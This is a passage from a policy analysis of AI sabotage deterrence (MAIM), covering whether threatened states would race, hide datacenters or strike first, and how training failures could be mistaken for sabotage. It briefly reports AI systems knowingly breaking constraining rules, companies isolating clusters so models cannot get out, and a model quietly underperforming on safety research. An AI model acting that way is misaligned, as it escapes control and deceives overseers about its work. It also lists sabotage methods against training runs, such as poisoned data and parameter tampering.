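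The largest gap in the record concerns targets that already have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on states without them, so we can't assume that their finding that retaliation rarely deters attackers applies to the United States and China. China in 1969 is the only target in this record that already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union did not attack it despite having a vastly larger arsenal. A nuclear power might therefore doubt a threat to bomb its datacenters. It might also react more dangerously if it believed the threat, since China put its nuclear weapons on alert in 1969 even though its force was small and talks were about to begin.

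## Would a threatened AI project speed up, hide or stop?

China in 1969 and Iran in 2003 both gave something up under pressure but kept the means to continue their programs. A state with a threatened AI project could do the same. It could also try to finish before anyone attacked. This option matters more for AI because a finished superintelligence might protect the state that built it.

### The cost of stopping

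In their RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that even a believable sabotage threat would stop a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its program either way. This contradicts the assumption in the small model described earlier that a state loses nothing by stopping as long as the threatener keeps its promise.

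Suppose that a finished program is worth *V* to the target and that a program it has stopped or lost is worth nothing. Let *d* again be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and let *H* be any further harm the attack does, such as wrecked power stations or dead engineers. The target does better to continue whenever

(1 − *d*) × *V* > *d* × *H*.

If *H* is zero, this holds for any *d* below 1. Even a state that puts the chance of sabotage at 95 percent may as well carry on, since it loses nothing by trying. The threatener can change that by making the attack more harmful. With *V* at 10 and *H* at 5, the state stops once *d* passes two-thirds. But the threatener then relies on punishment, which probably means threatening something worse than a spoiled training run.

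Hendrycks and Khoja's reply reduces what the target has to give up. If the threat covers only an intelligence recursion, the target can go on developing AI with people in charge of the research. Call the value of that safer route *S*, and suppose that sabotage would cost the target both routes. It then does better to give up the recursion when

*d* > (*V* − *S*) / (*V* + *H*).

With *V* at 10, *S* at 6 and *H* at zero, any *d* above 0.4 is enough, and the threatener doesn't need to add punishment. This answers the objection for a state that values the safer route highly. But *S* depends on what the target expects its rivals to do. If it thinks one of them will run a recursion anyway, it will expect its own human-led research to be obsolete soon. *S* might then fall to 2, and *d* would have to exceed 0.8. *S* also falls if the target suspects the threatener will object to human-led research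 next.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project, because that state will have to spend on protection what it could have spent on research. This would slow the project down.

### Finishing first

Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly assumes in its model that the first state to control AGI dominates the other in every domain. On these assumptions, a sabotage threat gives the target a reason to speed up so that it finishes before the attack.

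Speeding up helps a project less if rivals notice. Suppose rivals have a 5 percent chance each month of disabling a state's project that needs two years. Its chance of finishing is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. If the state could finish in one year, the chance would rise to 54 percent. But a crash program would need more chips and power, which would attract attention. If that doubled the monthly risk to 10 percent, the chance of finishing in a year would be 28 percent, about the same as if the state had not hurried.

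Hurrying also tends to make a project easier to sabotage. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security good enough to keep out hostile states would slow research a lot, so a state in a race would be tempted to do without it. Companies have already given in to similar pressure. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all say the companies may relax their safeguards if others do. He adds that companies used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks.

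Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and often to take years to produce practical advantages. If he is right, a state that sped up would become more capable but would never be safe from attack. His remark about finishing first is an objection to MAIM on its own assumptions, not a prediction. A government that shared MAIM's assumptions might still race.

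Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. A longer wait gives states more chances to miscalculate. She also thinks AGI could calm crises by helping leaders predict how others would react to a sanction or a blockade.

Kreps's argument works only if rivals can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the scale of training runs. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and China might see an advantage in secrecy. A sabotage threat makes disclosure even riskier, because the same information would help the threatener decide when to attack. A threatened state would therefore probably speed up in secret, adding to the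 uncertainty that Kreps wants to reduce.

The period may also be shorter than she supposed. In 2025 she assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here. On those estimates, racing would remove much less uncertainty than on hers.

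### What a project can hide

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM depends too much on watching chips, computing power and datacenters. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and they are far harder to see from abroad. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built the model for much less than American companies were spending on comparable ones, partly through better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

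A state can also hide what a datacenter is doing. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They could just as easily mistake a recursion for ordinary commercial work.

A project's staff are harder to hide for long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as ways of finding secret AI work, and each new researcher is one more person who might talk. Arnold thinks China has the advantage here, since its government can watch its people more closely and American laboratories are less secure. But Chinese companies reveal a good deal by releasing open models. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their progress look slower than it is,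 which would be sensible for a state that fears sabotage.

Large datacenters are the hardest part of an AI project to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the biggest ones are so large and produce so much heat that states cannot easily put them underground. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a government might power a hidden site without using the public grid. It would still have to build the site without anyone noticing.

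A smaller site is much easier to overlook. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice the load but couldn't tell it from that of a paper mill or a large hospital. Sensors might detect the vibration of cooling equipment underground, but the owner could dampen it. The sensors are also useful only for checking a suspected site, since they can't practically search a whole country.

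More efficient chips will let states hide more computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the computing that now takes 130 megawatts would take

130 / 1.6⁵ ≈ 12 megawatts

after five years, which is close to the size that blends in. The leading projects will have grown too, so a hidden site would not match them. But it might be enough for a state that wanted to preserve its best model and go on experimenting after an attack.

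Some hiding places are possible but impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that maintenance is the main difficulty with building under water, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair. A state could overcome this at great expense, but doing so would make sense only if the state's main aim were secrecy. Satellites would probably detect the construction, although the finished site would be much harder to find.

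For now, a threatened state would probably leave its largest datacenters visible but hide the work done inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, since companies and governments already keep secrets to stay ahead. But a sabotage threat gives even a state with no interest in winning the race a reason to hide its work.

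### Hardening as prudence or provocation

Hardening can be interpreted as either belligerence or prudence. Hendrycks and Khoja would see it as a sign of belligerence in a rival that refused to negotiate, while Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all recommend it to the United States as a prudent measure.

| What the state does | A prudent reason | What a threatener might suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Buries a datacenter | It fears missiles or drones | It wants a project that nobody can stop |
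| Spreads its computing over many sites | One failure won't halt everything | It is removing targets before a recursion |
| Vets researchers and restricts access | It fears theft | It is hiding the purpose of the work |
| Stores spare chips and copies of models | It may need to recover from a fire | It plans to continue after an attack |

A state's spending may reveal that it is hiding a datacenter, but not why. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* notes that commercial and evasive facilities would look quite different to an engineer. A rival that found an uneconomic datacenter on the seabed could therefore conclude that its owner was paying for concealment. But a state might do that because it wanted to dominate others or because it had received a sabotage threat.

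Hendrycks and Khoja's view of hardening creates a further problem for their strategy. They count its expense as a benefit of the threat, because it takes resources away from research, but they also treat hardening as possible evidence of hostile plans. A threat could therefore slow a rival down and also produce the evidence they would use to justify attacking it.

A state that expects to need protection also has good reasons not to wait until talks have failed. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, observes that states have to pay for most defensive measures in advance. A partial defence may be worth little, because an attacker can strike whichever weak point remains. A frightened state would therefore want to start early and protect everything, which would look alarming to outsiders.

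Successful hardening could also leave missiles as the only threat, as *Against racing to AGI* warns. The paper suggests that AI could help bring this about if a large project used so many AI systems to find and fix its own software flaws that even a powerful state could no longer break in. If the project had also begun to hide its work, the threatener might fire at the wrong datacenter.

The milder attacks on the MAIM ladder may already be less useful than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states with strong cyber forces have rarely managed severe, targeted damage, even in wartime. Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on lax security at most AI companies, but an intruder who can copy a model can't necessarily halt a project for months.

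### Security and siting in 2026

Most of the public argument over security at AI companies has been about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that American laboratories were building what they believed would be a decisive weapon with the security of an ordinary technology start-up. He feared that China would steal finished models or the technical secrets behind them. AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, judges that they are not on track to stop hostile states from stealing their models by 2027. It adds that strong security is expensive and that companies may abandon their plans for it.

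*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) focuses more on sabotage. It warns that leading American AI research is vulnerable to both espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, and covers the security of models, power supplies and imported hardware. Most of these assessments are from 2024 and 2025. Companies may have improved their security since then, and they have good reason not to publish the details.

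Protecting an AI model against theft can conflict with protecting it against sabotage. A company that mainly fears thieves will keep its best model in a few guarded places, while one that mainly fears saboteurs will want copies far apart, so that no single attack can destroy them all. Where a project keeps its models could therefore be a clue to what its owners fear, though a rival would need good spies to find the locations.

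The clearest plans in 2026 to disperse and bury datacenters are in the United Arab Emirates, and they followed Iranian missile and drone attacks in a regional war. There is little public evidence that any AI company has moved or buried a datacenter because it feared that a rival would sabotage its research.

Companies also have reasons for tighter security that don't involve foreign governments. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. A company might cut a research cluster off from outside networks to keep its own models from getting out. But a foreign intelligence service that lost its access as a result could easily think the company was hiding something.

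### What would make a state stop?

A threatened state would consider stopping only if it believed its rival might attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues allow that a government might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. The threat may therefore be most believable when the target is close to success and has the most to lose by stopping.

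The target would also have to think it could live with falling behind. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), argue that China could keep up by stealing American models and could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Mueller suggests China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology afterwards. A government that held these beliefs would value the safer route highly and could give up a recursion fairly easily. Oddly, better security at American companies would make it harder for China to stop, because China would be less able to keep up by stealing their models.

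There is some evidence that China could accept such a limit. A state that isn't racing gives up little by promising not to start a recursion, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A year earlier, *Against racing to AGI* had argued that no real race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open.

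But if Chinese leaders doubt that superintelligence is coming, and so aren't racing to build it, they may also doubt that anyone would go to war over it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction for now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the main governments already accept its view of the dangers. A government that came to accept that view would take the threat more seriously, but would also be more afraid of what a rival might do once it had stopped its own project.

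Fear of losing control of AI could resolve this difficulty. A government that thought a recursion might produce something it could not control would have its own reason to hold back, and the threat would only have to add to that reason. The United States would probably be harder to stop than China, because its leaders have so often said that the country must stay ahead and because its companies are already planning for a recursion.

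Either state would still have to convince its rivals that it had stopped. It could close a datacenter, which their satellites could see. But a recursion is a way of doing research, so if the state kept its computers running for ordinary customers, its rivals would have trouble telling whether the research had ended.

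## Would a threatened state strike first?

A state that expects sabotage, and can neither hide its AI project nor finish it in time, may consider attacking first. It could attack the threatener's AI project, so that both sides lose time. It could also attack the means of sabotage, such as the military units and networks behind a cyberattack. In the worked model described earlier, a security-seeking state attacked first only when it had little trust in the threatener's promise and hiding offered too little protection. Real governments also have to guess how frightened the other side is.

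### How fear of attack feeds on itself

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and finding a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can foresee this and so has a reason to shoot before the burglar does, which the burglar can foresee in turn.

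Two governments are in the same position if a surprise attack would give an advantage but both would prefer no war. A temptation to strike first that is too small to cause an attack by itself might then grow, because each side fears that the other will attack out of fear.

How much danger a state will tolerate depends on what it would lose from an attack and from striking first. Suppose it would lose 10 if its rival attacked and 6 if it struck first, and that striking first would remove the danger entirely. It does better to strike only if it puts the chance of attack above 60 percent. Two governments that each put the chance at 5 percent seem quite safe.

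But neither knows how nervous the other is. Suppose that each has a 5 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and that each percentage point of danger it sees in the rival makes it *m* points more likely to attack. If *m* is 0.5, each sees a 5 percent danger and becomes 2.5 points more likely to attack. The other notices, which adds another 1.25 points, and so on. Both end up at

5 / (1 − *m*) = 10 percent.

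The result is 25 percent when *m* is 0.8 and 50 percent when *m* is 0.9, although neither side has become greedier.

Schelling called this compounding of mutual fear a multiplier and asked whether rational players could fall victim to it. He found it surprisingly hard to produce. Two governments that reason well and know each other's situation will compare the danger with what they can tolerate, then either both attack or both hold back. Fear is more likely to build gradually if each side relies on an unreliable warning system. A more fearful government will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more dangerous to its rival, and the rival then becomes willing to act on weaker evidence too.

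History suggests that *m* is usually low. Governments have often been afraid of each other, but the political scientist Dan Reiter found in 1995 that only three wars since 1816 had begun with a preemptive attack: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

### What would striking first achieve?

In Schelling's example, whoever shoots first can no longer be shot. A nuclear first strike has a similar purpose if it can destroy the enemy's missiles before they launch. Attacking a rival's AI project may not offer this advantage. A cyber unit can attack from almost anywhere and keep copies of its tools in many places, so wrecking its country's datacenters would not necessarily disarm it. But if the threatener's own AI finds the software flaws that its saboteurs use, its datacenters would be part of its arsenal, and attacking them would be a form of self-protection.

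Cyberattacks do create a different reason to hurry. A government that has spent months getting into a rival's network can suddenly lose its access if the rival finds the intrusion or replaces the equipment. If the government expects a crisis, it may prefer to use the access while it still can. A threat that leads the rival to search its networks more carefully increases the pressure to act early, because both sides know their hidden access may not last.

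The kind of attack matters as well. Let *s* be the chance of sabotage if the target waits, and *k* the share of that danger that a first strike would remove. If sabotage would cost the target 10 and the strike would cost it *a*, striking pays when

*s* > *a* / (10 × *k*).

The figures below are invented, but they show how differently the options compare.

| First strike by the target | Cost (*a*) | Share of danger removed (*k*) | Worth it if the chance of sabotage is above |
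|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Open cyberattack | 3 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Physical attack on a state without nuclear weapons | 4 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Physical attack on a nuclear power | 9 | 0.8 | Never |

Covert sabotage has little downside for the threatened state but also removes little of the danger here, so the state would need to be fairly sure of trouble before using it. If sabotage removed half the danger, the state would only need to think trouble was 20 percent likely. A government can also begin covert sabotage without ever deciding to start a war, for instance by letting an intelligence agency damage a few machines that it had only been watching.

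Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, points out that a large physical attack would be obvious but a cyberattack, sabotage or even an assassination might stay hidden. This weakens the threat of retaliation, since a government has to know whom to punish. Strategists have long worried that nuclear weapons make smaller conflicts safer to start, because each side expects the other to avoid a big one. The fear that deters a state from launching a missile strike could therefore make it more willing to launch a cyberattack.

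A first strike between major powers over AI would probably begin with covert sabotage, which the victim might not recognise for weeks. An open cyberattack is a harder choice because it gives up the attacker's secrecy and reveals software flaws that the victim will then repair, while leaving the victim's missiles untouched.

### When leaders are tempted to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine the temptation to attack before a rival grows stronger. They ask about the political effects of AGI if progress continues, and leave the technical forecasts to others. The version that RAND published, as Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes it, sets out four variables:

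- how large the expected shift in power is, and what form it takes
- how well the available kinds of attack would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including demands it might make once it is stronger

AGI could score high or low on the first of these. If it spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to risk an attack. Rapid self-improvement would give that state much less time. Burdette and Demelash judge that a preventive attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", and more likely still if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last.

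The second variable depends partly on how states build AI. If progress requires a few enormous datacenters, an attacker has a few obvious targets. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened datacenters with spare capacity, so that no single attack could stop the work. How much an attack would harm the attacker depends mainly on whether it can stay limited, because a general war could cause the destruction that the attacker hoped to avoid.

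A sabotage threat affects the fourth variable most directly. A security-seeking state that had hoped to live with a stronger rival learns that the rival is ready to attack it. It may conclude that conflict is coming anyway and that it would do better to fight now. In Burdette and Demelash's terms, the threat makes the target more likely to launch a preventive attack, even though nothing about AGI itself has changed.

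They still consider war unlikely in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion after considering three scenarios for military action. Both versions also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

This complicates the case for MAIM, which focuses on the danger that a rival will get a monopoly. A state that has AGI knows the technology works and may have better weapons for attacking its competitors, whereas a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. If the target of a sabotage threat gets to AGI first, it will have the means to attack the threatener's project and a recent reason to distrust the threatener. It might therefore launch its first strike after winning the race, to prevent anyone from undoing the result.

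The abstract reprinted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the future into four phases: both superpowers pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The report warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI appears. A government waiting for its last chance to attack might then never be sure that the chance had come, or might repeatedly believe that it had.

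### The hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues thought MAIM would be unstable because neither side could tell when a rival's AI had become dangerous. They warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr later argued that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each superpower having enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate. Both sides experimented with weapons that might have removed this ability, but their political leaders recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. MAIM instead depends on each side's ability to strike first and succeed, so a state has less reason to feel safe while it waits.

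Hendrycks and Khoja give the same answer here as they do about poor visibility, that the dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They think that discussing the threat openly makes the situation safer. They are right about the source of much of the fear, because a government that thinks a rival could soon disarm it can become frightened without any doctrine.

The multiplier helps to separate the two sources of danger. Suppose that the race alone gives each side a 5 percent chance of attacking, with *m* at 0.5, so that both end up at 10 percent. A declared sabotage threat then puts both governments on guard and raises *m* to 0.8. If the threat does nothing to slow the race, the chance of attack rises to 25 percent. But the threat might also persuade both sides to avoid a recursion, which would remove some of their original reasons to attack. If the starting chance fell from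 5 percent to 2, the result would be

2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 percent,

which is no better or worse than before the threat. On these numbers, MAIM has to remove more than three-fifths of the original danger before it makes a first strike less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that clear rules and regular talks would keep *m* low. Rehman and colleagues doubt that the rules can be clear enough.

### What happens in exercises

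War games give some idea of how people behave under this kind of pressure. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advise the American government during an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that the first state to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

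The haste is as worrying as the aggression, because those procedures give somebody a chance to ask whether the intelligence was sound or how the rival would interpret the response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise in the series, based on a robot insurgency. Its participants wanted the government to prepare before a crisis by improving its ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, making critical infrastructure more resilient and writing a detailed response plan.

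A larger game, with 580 players, suggests that fear alone may not make the vulnerable side strike first. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published the results in 2023. The players handled a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some learned that their nuclear command systems might be open to cyberattack, and some had a cyberweapon that could exploit such a weakness in the other side's systems. Players who felt vulnerable were not immediately inclined to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their cyberweapon and used it in an aggressive campaign against the other side's nuclear forces.

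If the same holds for AI, the state making the threat may be more dangerous than the frightened target. But the game was about nuclear command systems, which a state can partly replace with backups and human messengers. A state that expected to lose a race permanently might have behaved differently. None of these exercises can reproduce what a Chinese or American leader would feel with a real war at stake, and the players in the RAND exercises were advising only the US government.

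In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes proposes that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options to study include military strikes on Chinese datacenters, even before China has AGI. The arms analyst William Hartung objected that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. Studying strikes does not commit the United States to them, and Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. But Chinese planners can read the report too, and it gives them another reason to estimate *s* on the high side.

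### Why nuclear powers might hold back

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the best reason to expect restraint. He doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear rival, and he argues that it would not provide a perfect defence, partly because the rival could find other ways to deliver its weapons. Therefore, even if AGI made a state vastly richer and stronger in conventional weapons, that state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

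His argument gives a threatened state two reasons not to strike first. A state that could still retaliate after losing the race would have less to fear from losing it. And a state that attacked a nuclear power's datacenters would risk a nuclear response whether or not it had AGI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say this expectation of a devastating second strike played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from total war.

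Practical obstacles also weigh against a first strike. Mazarr estimates that each country has hundreds of targets, so a physical attack would have to be enormous to stop an AI program, and the victim could hardly mistake it for a limited warning. A smaller attack would infuriate the victim while leaving most of its program running.

No nuclear power has yet started a preventive war against another. American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, while each country was still weak, but the United States attacked neither. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999, but they fought over territory and kept the fighting limited. This record is reassuring, but there have been few pairs of hostile nuclear powers, and none of these states thought its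 rival was about to invent something that would end the rivalry for good.

Fearon's argument will restrain only leaders who believe it, because leaders act on what they think AGI can do, as Mueller cautioned. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

A rough calculation shows how much the belief matters. Let *u* be the chance, in a leader's opinion, that the rival's AGI will leave the country defenceless, and let *w* be the chance that attacking the rival's project will lead to nuclear war. Suppose that the leader considers the two disasters equally bad and thinks the attack has an even chance of stopping the project. Attacking then looks better than waiting if

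0.5 × *u* > *w*.

If *w* is 10 percent, *u* has to be above 20 percent for an attack to seem the safer choice. A leader who agreed with Fearon might put *u* at 2 percent and would never consider attacking. A leader convinced that superintelligence defeats every weapon might put it at 50 percent and would see attacking as safer. Both could have the same intelligence reports and the same fear of nuclear war.

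Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems obviously right, but Clark noted that, according to Burdette and Demelash's findings, a leader who believes it is more likely to attack. This problem is acute for MAIM, which depends on leaders taking superintelligence seriously, because a leader who does so without also accepting Fearon's argument has the strongest motive to strike first.

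## Could an accidental training failure be taken for foreign sabotage?

A government that expects sabotage will look for signs of it, and a large training run produces plausible signs almost every day. Chips fail, calculations go wrong without warning, and finished models turn out worse than their makers hoped. Covert sabotage would cause much the same problems. A government could therefore retaliate for an attack that never happened, or mistake a real attack for an accident.

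### How training fails without an enemy

Training a large model means running thousands of AI chips in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, then they all exchange results and adjust the model together. If one chip stops, the rest usually have to wait while engineers restart the run from the last saved copy of the model.

A part that rarely fails on its own therefore causes constant trouble in a big cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that lets AI chips communicate, gives the example of network links that each last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so in a cluster with 100,000 links the first failure should come after about

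43,800 / 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours,

or 26 minutes.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) contains the best-known record of training interruptions. In 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them for maintenance and similar reasons. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

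Newer clusters are several times larger and fail more often. Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company ByteDance had 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, which are harder to spot, in three months on only 9,600 chips. ByteDance's figures are not comparable with Meta's because it must be counting much smaller events.

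Most training failures have ordinary causes. Salpekar and colleagues classify 678 unexpected interruptions in a training run on about 32,000 chips. Faulty memory on the chips caused 23 percent of them, and software bugs caused 7 percent. Only seven interruptions, or 1 percent, had no known cause.

*Silent data corruption* is harder to diagnose. A chip gives a wrong answer but reports no error, and the mistake spreads through the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happens every week or two when it trains its Gemini models, and adds that heavy use can bring out defects that factory tests missed. In Meta's 32,000-chip run, numerical errors of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, which took from several hours to several days to trace. In one case, a faulty machine made 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jump by more than ten million, which an investigator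 who expected sabotage might well find suspicious.

Training can also go wrong when every chip works. The "loss", a measure of the model's error, normally falls during training. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes loss spikes, in which the error suddenly rises and does not recover for some time, so engineers have to go back to an earlier copy of the model. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) attributes such instability partly to the complexity of the models. It also lists software faults, power cuts and broken cooling systems among the causes of failure. Some faults raise no alarm, and *Mycroft* (2025) describes runs that stop and leave chips idle until somebody notices.

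A disappointing model may be the most ambiguous kind of failure, because nobody knows exactly how good it should have been. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, so an AI's own behavior can also cause poor results.

China may have more of these failures as it moves to its own chips. *SIGMA* (2025) finds frequent disruptions in large training runs on newly introduced AI chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had delayed a model after persistent technical trouble training it on Huawei's chips. A government that had encouraged companies to use domestic chips might prefer foreign sabotage to bad engineering as an explanation for a failure.

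### Why sabotage would look the same

Hendrycks and colleagues think this ambiguity helps saboteurs. They note that training outcomes are hard to predict even without bugs, "providing cover to many cyberattacks". Nearly every method of sabotage they propose resembles a failure that could happen by accident.

| What the engineers see | An innocent cause | A method of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips drop out more often than usual | Defective memory | A cyberattack that makes chips fail, or that disrupts the software for handling faulty ones |
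| Numbers inside the model go wrong | Silent data corruption | Tampering with the model's parameters |
| The training error jumps | Unstable calculations | Poisoned training data |
| The datacenter overheats or loses power | Broken equipment | An attack on the cooling or power supply |
| The finished model disappoints | A poor design choice | A long, quiet degradation of the training process |

They expect such attacks to bring "minimal diplomatic fallout", presumably because the victim will blame chance or be unable to prove sabotage. But they also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and a victim who has heard the threat is less likely to blame chance.

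In Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon makes a related point about military systems. When a system fails, its owner does not know whether an adversary has got in or the fault is the owner's own. He thinks this could mildly favor peace if both sides have the problem, because it makes any complex operation riskier to start. That is plausible for a government planning an invasion with computers it doesn't trust. A failed training run creates the same doubt but doesn't affect the missiles or cyberweapons a government might use to retaliate.

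### How a threat changes the interpretation of a failure

An illustrative calculation shows how much a threat can matter. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that before any threat, a government thinks 2 percent of serious unexplained failures are sabotage. One of its biggest training runs then fails during a diplomatic crisis. A saboteur can choose when to strike and a faulty chip can't, so the government reckons that a failure at such a moment is three times as likely under sabotage as under an accident. The chance of sabotage is then

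(3 × 0.02) / (3 × 0.02 + 0.98) ≈ 6 percent.

Now suppose that a rival has declared itself ready to sabotage the project, and that this has raised the government's starting belief to 10 percent. The same failure gives

(3 × 0.10) / (3 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 25 percent.

At 6 percent, the government would probably ask its engineers to find the fault. At 25 percent, it would probably ask its intelligence services as well, and some officials would want to prepare a response.

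Some increase in suspicion after a threat is reasonable, because a state that says it is ready to sabotage a project is more likely to do it than one that has never considered the idea. But if the threatener is waiting to see whether the target complies and has not yet sabotaged anything, the true share of failures caused by sabotage is still 2 percent or less, and the target's suspicion is at least four times too high.

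The gap grows if a second failure occurs and the government treats it as separate evidence of the same strength. Its estimate then rises to 50 percent with the threat and 16 percent without it. This is often bad reasoning, because one defect can cause several failures. Meta traced its 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines.

An unexplained failure is also very likely to coincide with a crisis by chance. A cluster with one failure every 18 minutes has 80 a day. If 1 percent of them have no known cause, as in Meta's smaller run, an unexplained failure will occur on most days. Few would be serious enough to be reported to a minister, but an intelligence service looking for suspicious timing would nearly always find some.

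### The *Maine* and Stuxnet

Governments have mistaken accidents for sabotage, and have also made the opposite mistake. The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 people. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and relations between Spain and the United States were already bad. Spain proposed a joint investigation, but the United States insisted on its own. In March, a US Navy court of inquiry concluded that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition, though it could not say who had laid the mine. Spanish investigators blamed an explosion inside the ship, partly because nobody had reported the column of water or the dead fish they would have expected from a mine. Many American newspapers had already blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by late April.

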